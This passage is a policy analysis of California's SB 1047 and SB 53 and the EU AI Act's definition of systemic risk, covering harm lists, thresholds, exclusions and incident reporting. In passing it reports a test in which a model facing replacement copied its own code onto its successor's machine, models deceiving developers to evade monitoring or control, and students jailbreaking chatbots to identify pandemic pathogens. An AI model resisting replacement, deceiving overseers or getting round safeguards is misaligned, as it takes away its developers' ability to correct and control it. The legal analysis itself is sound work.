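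The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill "rife with ambiguities", citing its definition of artificial intelligence and its standard of "reasonable assurance" but not its residual clause. Legislators later replaced that standard with reasonable care. Another of the firm's arguments applies well to open lists. At the time, the bill required companies to certify, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms their models might cause. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell companies to name every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain length. Legislators dropped the threat of perjury, which weakened the incentive to disclose too much, but a company unsure what an open list covers still has that incentive.

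The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), on behalf of a coalition of trade groups, complained that the definition of critical harm was so broad that it included automated phishing campaigns. A campaign that a model ran with limited human oversight could have counted as theft, but to be a critical harm it would also have had to do at least $500 million of damage, a threshold the Chamber did not mention. If the average victim lost $1,000, that would take half a million victims.

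The Chamber also asked whether releasing a model could ever meet the standard of reasonable care if the developer couldn't completely rule out its use to make a CBRN weapon. This question was harder to answer. Negligence law does not demand zero risk, so the answer must sometimes be yes. But courts expect more care when the possible harm is worse, and no court had decided how much care is enough when the harm is a pandemic.

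### Answering for what other people do

Many opponents objected to holding a developer responsible for what someone else did with its model. The trade associations SIIA and CTA (2024) argued that the bill would force developers to "anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". They thought this would effectively prohibit releasing adaptable models, although adaptability is what makes the models useful. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Criminal law can punish an attacker afterwards, but it may not deter someone prepared to die in the attack.

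The Chamber compared AI developers to engine designers. It argued that nobody makes an engine designer guarantee that no one will ever build a dangerous car around the engine, or holds the designer automatically liable if someone does. SB 1047 would not have made liability automatic either, since a developer that took reasonable care would have met the bill's duty of care. The analogy still raises a fair question about why AI developers should be treated differently.

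Anthropic had already answered this objection in July. It argued that a laptop manufacturer isn't responsible if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. Anthropic said that AI developers, by contrast, can in principle train a model not to take part in destructive behaviour, and should therefore investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

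Anthropic's answer is convincing for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can also watch for misuse and cut off users. It is weaker once the developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can then train the refusals away. The model is then more like the Chamber's engine, although the developer chose to publish it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was also unsure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after extensive fine-tuning by strangers. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached a separate threshold, nearly a third of the main one. The committee cited OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. It compared this with leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data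 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

The Chamber gave the example of a third party that fine-tunes a model on CBRN data that the original developer had left out. When the Chamber wrote, the bill already required only reasonable care and counted only harms that the model had "materially enabled". The developer could have argued that the added data, rather than its model, had enabled the harm. That argument might have failed if the model had contributed most of the skill needed to use the data.

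The exclusion for public information answered part of this objection, but its wording was flawed. The committee had called the June version imperfect, and the final version covered only information that an ordinary person could have found without the model. If the attacker was a trained virologist who could have found everything in an afternoon, but an ordinary person could not, the exclusion would not have applied, even though the model gave the attacker almost no help. The developer would have had to rely on the causation test, which took account of the actual attacker's resources, and argue that the model had not materially enabled the harm.

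### Small models and harmless uses

The Chamber thought that a threshold based on compute and cost was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms unchecked. It gave no example, but one possibility is a model trained only on DNA and protein sequences. Such a model might use a thousandth of the compute of a large chatbot and still be more useful to someone making bioweapons.

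The committee had accepted that the compute threshold might need to be lowered. It judged that GPT-4, with roughly a tenth of the threshold's compute, was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, but that a later model of the same size might be. Yearly updates by a state agency would have worked reasonably well for general-purpose models that became more efficient. They would have been a poor way to cover the DNA model, because a threshold low enough to include it would also have included any chatbot of the same size that cost enough to train. The agency also could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have excluded most small models wherever the agency set the compute threshold.

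A law that covered small, dangerous models would also put the burden of testing on start-ups and university laboratories. Several opponents, including the Chamber, said they were defending those developers, so they probably would not have welcomed the change.

Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite worry, that the threshold would soon cover too many companies. It cited an estimate that training compute for AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. The firm compared the threshold to American export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers", which would cover today's smartphones. This is a good argument against fixed numbers, but the firm also complained that the agency would have unchecked discretion to change them. The committee thought its text constrained the agency considerably, because any new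 threshold had to reflect the scientific literature and international standards and apply to the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

(The firm was wrong about one detail. It claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold, including Meta's Llama 3.1. But Meta had trained that model from scratch, and the threshold applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered.)

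Other opponents thought the state should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies build it. The same model can suggest recipes or help run a water treatment plant. The company that installs it in the plant knows how the plant works and whom it serves, but the original developer may know neither. It therefore makes sense to give the installer most of the responsibility for an accident at the plant, and to give an employer most of the responsibility if its hiring software discriminates.

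A law based on uses makes less sense for the weapons on SB 1047's list. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a nerve agent has not deployed the chatbot in a high-risk environment, and no business other than the developer is involved. Such a law could punish the attacker, but it would not require anyone to test the model first.

### The requests that changed the text

Anthropic's July letter had the clearest effect on the bill. The company got much of what it wanted on enforcement, less on coverage and nothing on the harm list.

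| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Remove the residual clause | Kept the clause |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives | No such exclusion |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as a new one only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, together with the compute threshold |
| Let a state agency raise the compute threshold | The agency could update it by yearly regulation |
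| Consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |

In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. It did not raise the residual clause again. Perhaps an unclear list of harms worried the company less once legislators had limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred.

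The amendments did not win over the other main opponents. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the amendments had greatly improved the bill but still asked the Assembly to reject it, and the Chamber told Newsom that the bill could not be fixed.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message was mostly about which models a law should cover. He asked whether that should depend on the cost and computation needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks regardless of those factors. He did not mention the residual clause, "mass casualties", "materially enabled" or the exclusion for public information.

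Newsom rejected two of the opponents' broader arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. Here he directly disagreed with OpenAI and Lofgren, who wanted federal rules. But he shared Lofgren's demand for evidence, and both wrote of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety".

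Newsom objected to the bill's coverage. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

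Both complaints are that size is a poor measure of danger, since it misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless uses. They are consistent as criticism but much harder to satisfy in one law. Answering the first would require a wider law that looks at what small models can do. Answering the second would require a law that looks at where people use a model, and many large models would then be exempt for most purposes. The imaginary DNA model is small and dangerous, so a law built on the first complaint would cover it. A law built on the second might still leave it out, because a hobbyist could run it in a garage, with no sensitive data and no critical decisions.

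The second complaint also doesn't account for how general-purpose models work. The same model that summarises someone's email might answer a question about nerve agents, so a developer can't test only the email function. The bill placed no duties on ordinary businesses that used a covered model for basic tasks. Its main duties fell on the developer, once for the whole model. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed how burdensome even those were, summing up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling people what it is and following it. That summary is too generous to the bill, which also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

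Fortune (2024) interpreted Newsom's veto message as a request for a future bill limited to AI in high-risk environments that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Such a bill would have dropped much of what SB 1047 was meant to do. The message is less definite than that, and Newsom also wrote that California must adopt safety protocols. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

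### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom also convened a group of experts to advise on next steps. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047 in a Fortune article. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill.

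The working group studied frontier models, a category that largely excludes the small models at the centre of Newsom's veto. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group described frontier models as the most capable of the foundation models, which are general-purpose and take large amounts of data and compute to produce. A small model trained only on DNA, by contrast, is not general-purpose and does not take as much data or compute.

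Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. SB 1047 had used the same idea without the name, first in its "significantly more difficult" test and later in the phrase "materially enabled" and the exclusion for public information. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, but a legislature still has to choose whose abilities to measure it against, because a model may add a great deal to what a novice could do with a search engine and very little to what a virologist could do.

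The comparison also changes over time. If every new model is compared with those already on the market, each may add only a little, even though together they add a lot. SB 1047's exclusion avoided this by leaving covered models out of the comparison.

Bommasani and colleagues considered basing coverage thresholds on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making the model, the model's properties, or its effects in the world (such as its number of users). They thought thresholds based only on the developer were generally undesirable. They found compute the most attractive measure of cost, but for most purposes preferred to combine it with other measures. Results from risk evaluations and evidence of a model's actual effects seemed promising to them for safety rules, though both had practical problems. For example, a developer can't count a model's users until it is released.

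This advice fits Newsom's view that compute alone is not enough, but its effect depends on how lawmakers combine the thresholds. A law covers fewer models if they must meet both thresholds, as SB 1047 required for compute and cost, and more if meeting either is enough. The first method would address Newsom's complaint about basic functions, and the second would address his complaint about small models. A legislature could use both, for instance by covering any model that fails a risk evaluation and exempting large ones that pass, but then someone would have to evaluate the small models too.

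Bommasani and colleagues also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the numbers in thresholds, and to replace compute if it stopped being a useful measure. Loring, in *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, lists adaptive thresholds among the main recommendations, along with transparency and adverse event reporting. The agency under SB 1047 could not have switched to another measure, and even its limited power over the compute figure had alarmed Andreessen Horowitz and NetChoice. An adjustable law keeps up with the technology better, but it requires companies to trust whoever adjusts it.

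The experts also found that, since the veto, the companies' own reporting had shown concerning jumps in capability across threat categories, a passage Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted when he expanded SB 53. This weakened the claim that the harms on SB 1047's list were purely theoretical, although a jump in capability is not an attack. The experts did not give lawmakers a ready-made list of harms to replace the one in SB 1047, so Wiener had to draft one himself for SB 53, which "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

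## SB 53: the list of catastrophic risks that became California law

Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers at AI companies and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Wiener's amendments of 8 July added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, which depended on a definition of "catastrophic risk". Legislators amended the bill three more times, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The last changes were so large that the bill had to go back to committee on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day. The Senate, which had passed a much earlier version 37 to 0, accepted the changes 29 to 8.

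### From the July draft to the enacted text

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the July draft in its analysis for a 16 July hearing, and AGORA has the enacted text.

| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Only frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Narrower |
| Structure | "Dangerous capability" is a separate term | The listed behaviours are part of "catastrophic risk" | Simpler |
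| Casualties | Death of or serious injury to more than 100 people | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people | Wider |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring losses in equity value | Mostly narrower |
| Adding up harm | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" | Narrower |
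| CBRN weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Unchanged | None |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Much narrower |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower |
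| Control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Unchanged | None |
| Exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, and some harm caused together with other software | Narrower |

In July, the committee changed the number of casualties, the wording on property and the named crimes. Most of the other changes came in September. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, dates the lower casualty number to 5 September, but the committee's July amendments already had it. Nobody gave much of a reason for either number. At a hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Wiener that a hundred seemed like a lot and asked where he had got it. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later recalled that they "had to pick a number."

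Of the larger changes, only the lower casualty threshold widened the definition. That change probably matters less than it seems to, because tests before a release can't predict the size of an attack that precisely.

The July draft of SB 53 defined a "dangerous capability" as the capacity to do one of four things, and a catastrophic risk had to involve one of them. The committee's amendments would have required a developer to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tell the attorney general the first time a model reached one. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill's overlapping terms were confusing, much as the committee had complained about SB 1047 a year earlier. In September, legislators dropped the term and moved its list into the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must still describe how it identifies capabilities that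 could pose such a risk, but it does not have to report when a model acquires one.

### What makes a risk catastrophic

Under the enacted text, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It is the risk that something a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether developing, storing, using or deploying it, will "materially contribute" to a large enough disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

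- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it engages in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must both meet the severity threshold and involve one of the three listed behaviours. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* presents the threshold and the three behaviours as four alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. On that reading, a model that escaped its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could do only minor damage, such as deleting a spreadsheet. The actual definition excludes some very large disasters. If engineers relied on a model's incorrect calculations and their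 bridge collapsed, killing 200 people, the model would have engaged in none of the three listed behaviours.

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Foreseeability presumably rules out disasters that no developer could have anticipated, and materiality rules out remote chances, but it's hard to say how remote. A one in a thousand chance of killing 10,000 people sounds material, and a one in a billion chance probably isn't. Since large developers write their own thresholds, they will be the first to judge the probabilities in between.

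The definition covers storage and use as well as deployment, so it includes stolen models, as SB 1047's did, and models that a company uses only internally. "Materially contribute" looks easier to satisfy than SB 1047's "materially enabled", because something can contribute to a disaster that would have happened anyway. If an attacker had two companies' models and either would have been enough, both may have contributed. Neither developer could then argue, as it might have under SB 1047, that the attack would have happened without its model. A court could still decide that the two phrases mean the same thing.

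The change to "single incident" matters most for harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a model acting on its own cheats a million people out of $2,000 each over six months. The July draft would have counted this as one scheme causing $2 billion in losses. The developer could now argue that these were a million separate incidents, each far below the threshold. A computer worm that spread from one release to thousands of companies would more likely count as a single incident, but the statute doesn't define the term.

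### Cyberattacks that people direct

The most important cut narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whether or not a person directed it. For example, a criminal gang might have a model write ransomware, but choose which hospitals to attack and approve each step itself, and 150 patients might die. The July wording would have covered the risk of such an attack, but the enacted wording does not, however much of the work the model did.

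Whether an attack is on the list depends on whether a person supervised the model during it, regardless of whether anyone wanted it to happen. If the gang gave the model a list of hospitals and left it alone for a week, the attack could well qualify, although the developer might argue that giving the order was itself a meaningful intervention. Other cases will be harder to judge. A person who approves every command without reading it probably isn't providing meaningful oversight, but one who checks the results each evening and changes the targets probably is.

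The trade groups had argued that ransomware attacks already threaten infrastructure without advanced AI, and that existing software tools can also "assist" in an attack. Their objection to the wording was reasonable, since even a spell-checker could assist with a phishing email. But legislators could have fixed the wording by requiring expert-level assistance, as they did for weapons.

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the list by marginal risk, an idea it took from Newsom's expert group. The committee wrote that each item used to require expert-level knowledge. For example, launching a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malware and find flaws to exploit on its own. This reasoning supports the July wording at least as well as the final one, because a model that writes working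 malware for a novice has supplied the missing expertise whether or not the novice then supervises the attack. SB 53 applies the reasoning to nerve agents but not to computer viruses.

Wiener was still describing the broader list after legislators had narrowed it. At the 11 September hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a colleague asked him what the worst scenario was. One of his examples was models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid, but by then the bill no longer covered models that only made this easier. He also mentioned models that had tried to get children to commit suicide, and said that this "may or may not" be within the bill's definitions. Individual deaths are not, because they fall far below the severity threshold.

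### The other listed behaviours

Only the weapons item clearly covers a model that helps a person who stays in charge throughout. The committee contrasted a search engine, which might point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model that could guide the same person through making a new one. It also cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students using chatbots got around the safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Identifying a pathogen is much easier than making one, so the exercise is only modest evidence of expert-level help, but the chatbots also produced protocols and suggested which DNA-synthesis companies might not screen orders.

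The committee's evidence on chemical weapons fits the law less well. In 2022 researchers modified an AI system for designing drugs to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A specialised system like that is not a foundation model, so SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

The item on other crimes now names murder and assault instead of referring to a "serious or violent felony." Murder was already a serious felony, so naming it changed nothing. Arson was also covered as a serious felony, but it no longer is. If a model acting alone started fires that destroyed $2 billion of empty buildings, the item would not apply unless the model had started them through a cyberattack. The item still covers extortion and theft, although the trade groups wanted legislators to exclude blackmail and theft by deception.

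The statute doesn't explain what it means for a model to evade control. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, called this risk highly abstract and predicted that it would lead to investigations based on what a model might do. The committee had examples, but all came from tests. In one, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer where developers planned to install its successor.

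This item may be the widest on the list, because it requires neither a crime nor a lack of supervision. Jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, are a difficult case. It seems more natural to say that the user has evaded the developer's control and the model is obeying the user. But if a court decided that a jailbroken model had itself evaded the developer's control, the list would cover many human-directed cyberattacks that it otherwise excludes. The statute asks courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives some support to that broader reading.

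### The exclusions and the rule on share prices

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It drops SB 1047's requirement that an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. The exclusion should still not apply to a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, Calvin's example for SB 1047, because none of the papers closely resembles the finished protocol. A developer also can't cite a rival's chatbot as the public source, because the source can't be a foundation model of any size.

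The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government is new. In 2024, Anthropic asked for an exclusion for military and intelligence operations but did not get one. The new exclusion is wider, since it would also cover a federal health agency. It doesn't cover state governments or private companies, so the same use of the same model could count as a catastrophic risk in a state agency but not in a federal one. It's unclear whether the exclusion would apply if a model escaped during a lawful federal project, because the risk would come partly from the project and partly from the model.

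The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

Under section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property anywhere in the chapter. This rule has its own section after the penalties, although the committee's September analysis put it in the list of exclusions. Section 1107.2 of the Labor Code repeats the rule for the whistleblower provisions.

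The rule greatly affects how financial harm is counted. If a model attacked a bank and destroyed $300 million worth of data, and the bank's shares then lost $5 billion, the attack would fall well short of the threshold because the share losses would not count. The data would count because the statute defines property as tangible or intangible. Losses on bonds or currencies might also count, since they are not equity.

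### How the list differs from SB 1047's

SB 53's list of harms is broader than SB 1047's in a few ways. SB 1047 counted a CBRN weapon only if it caused mass casualties, whereas SB 53 also counts property damage. A radiological device that made a city centre unusable without hurting many people could therefore count under SB 53, if a model had given expert-level help with it. SB 53 also covers cyberattacks on any target, not only critical infrastructure, and adds models evading control.

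But SB 1047 covered cyberattacks for which a model gave a person precise instructions. It also covered a model's own conduct under "limited" human oversight, and most Penal Code crimes that require at least gross negligence. Its threshold for property damage was half of SB 53's, and it added up the damage from related cyberattacks.

SB 53 also has no residual clause for other grave harms, and neither did the July draft. Conventional explosives, for example, are not CBRN weapons. If a model gave someone expert help in building a bomb that killed 300 people, a court could probably have treated that as another grave harm under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control.

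### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Legislators made the main changes to the definition in September, when they limited two kinds of incident to cases that result in actual death or injury.

| Event | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorization | Always counts | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
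| A catastrophic risk materializes | Counts if harm results | Same wording, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always counts | Counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
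| A model first reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Not included (the committee added it in July) | Not included |

Critics objected most to the change on stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag". The state would most want to know about a theft before the thief does anything, but SB 53 now requires a report only after someone is hurt. By then the developer may not know that its stolen model was involved. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

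Any injury to one person is enough to make a loss of control reportable, even if it is only a broken wrist and nothing worse could have happened. A loss of control that destroyed $900 million of data would not be reportable if nobody was hurt, because the damage falls below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it has caused no harm. A developer must report a model that lied to it to avoid monitoring only if the way the model did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company could easily disagree with the state about whether that condition was met.

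Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee's September analysis gives the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. A company would surely call the police in that case, but the enacted text doesn't seem to require it. The 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, and an unreleased bioweapon has probably not caused any harm yet.

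Senator Scott Wiener described the July draft as covering "model-enabled CBRN threats". But even that draft required harm to have occurred, unless the weapon-maker had obtained the model through a theft or the model had deceived its developer.

### What depends on the definition

A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased weights. It must also explain how the developer reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

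SB 53 lets each company set its own capability thresholds. A company could choose a very high one and comply with the law while doing little, though outsiders could at least see what it had chosen.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The July draft would have made the assessments of internal use public, but the enacted law keeps the summaries confidential.

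Frontier developers of any size must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company knowingly made a false public claim that its model could not help a person run a cyberattack, it might not have broken this rule, because such help no longer counts as a catastrophic risk. Laws on deceptive advertising could still apply.

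The whistleblower rules define catastrophic risk slightly more widely, referring to foundation models instead of frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can also warn about one of its smaller models. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's other rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The risk that a model might steal $2 billion without hurting anyone would count as catastrophic, but a warning about it might not qualify for protection.

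In the July draft, the whistleblower protections covered contractors, unpaid advisers and board members. They now cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition of critical safety incident determines which employees qualify, not what they may disclose, and a risk can be catastrophic before it has harmed anyone. A later San Francisco Public Press article therefore appears to misread the law when it reports that employees mostly have protection only after a problem has led to injury or death. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

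Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers are subject to them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, for failures such as not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident or not following the framework. The committee's July amendments had allowed up to $10 million, but only for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum by 50 casualties and got $20,000 per life. That figure is slightly misleading, because the penalty is for breaking the disclosure rules and SB 53 leaves other legal remedies for the deaths in place.

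SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, this override is also narrow, and a city could argue that it can still pass a rule about human-directed cyberattacks.

### Who asked for the late changes

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and many of the changes match the trade groups' July letter. The groups had objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention", and to counting a scheme or course of conduct. They had also asked for exclusions for publicly available data, nonmaterial contributions and federal operations. Legislators made nearly all of these changes.

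The bill faced other pressure besides the letter. Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry in late August, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Mebust told San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had also taken part. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade group.

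Nobody has said who asked for which edit, so it is unclear who wanted human-directed cyberattacks off the list. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. SB 53 makes a much smaller concession. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reporting.

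Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, concluded that lobbying had weakened the law. Besides the change on stolen weights, critics regretted the loss of independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. Transformer judged that without audits, enforcement would be more "trust" than "verify", because it would depend largely on insiders speaking up. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that the final law was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower whistleblower rules as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets.

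The critics in these articles said little about the list of harms. That is a bit surprising, because the list determines which risks a company's safety plan has to cover, and the audits would only have checked whether the company was following its plan.

### No review of the harm list

The Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. The statute does not require anyone to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". This omission was already in the July draft, which would have let the attorney general change who counted as a large developer but not which harms counted.

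Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which legislators might use to judge whether the list is working. But developers have to report only incidents that the definitions already cover. If a gang used a model to shut down a power grid, the developer would have no duty to report it, and the attack might never appear in the summary.

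SB 53's property damage threshold is fixed at $1 billion, while SB 1047's would have risen with consumer prices. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the law would cover somewhat smaller disasters. Any other change to the list would need a new bill, and in November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

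## The EU AI Act: an open definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models in one sentence, Article 3(65). The definition doesn't name any weapon, crime or type of attack, and it doesn't set a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Unlike California's legislation, the Act's articles contain no list of catastrophic harms for these models.

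### The definition, phrase by phrase

In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The Act doesn't specify how strictly to read "specific to". On a strict reading, it covers only risks that weaker models don't pose. That would exclude phishing emails and discrimination between job applicants, because small models can already do both. On a looser reading, a risk counts if high capabilities make it much worse, for instance because the model can tailor each phishing email to its victim.

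The strict reading would also have an odd effect over time, because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, not a fixed level. If two models can help a novice make a nerve agent this year and fifty can in two years, the risk might stop being specific to the most advanced models as it became more common.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This is an odd requirement for a definition meant to cover mass deaths, and it is probably there because the EU adopted the Act mainly under its treaty power to harmonise the internal market. It shouldn't exclude much, because a court would almost certainly accept that a pandemic affects the market.

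The impact can come from the models' "reach" or from their negative effects. A model that most European companies depended on might therefore qualify on reach alone, because an outage would stop their work, even if its answers never harmed anyone.

The negative effects can be on public health or safety, on public security, on fundamental rights or on "the society as a whole". California's lists mostly concern the first three. Fundamental rights in the EU include privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination, none of which SB 53 covers. The reference to society as a whole resembles a residual clause, but it is looser than SB 1047's because the effects don't have to be comparable in severity to any named harm.

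These effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable". SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable, while the EU's wording also covers unforeseeable harms once they have happened.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them. A model that often writes insecure code fits this condition well, because thousands of companies could copy the same flaw into their software. A terrorist who uses one chatbot account to make one biological weapon fits it less well, because the pathogen spreads outside the value chain. A regulator could argue that every product built on the model spreads its information about pathogens, even if only one person misuses it.

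The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. That version has no numbers either. Article 3(2) defines risk in general as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it doesn't explain how to combine them. A 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both work out at ten expected deaths. Most people would worry more about the second, but the Act leaves the provider, and later the Commission, to decide whether to treat it as the greater risk.

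### How a model comes to have systemic risk

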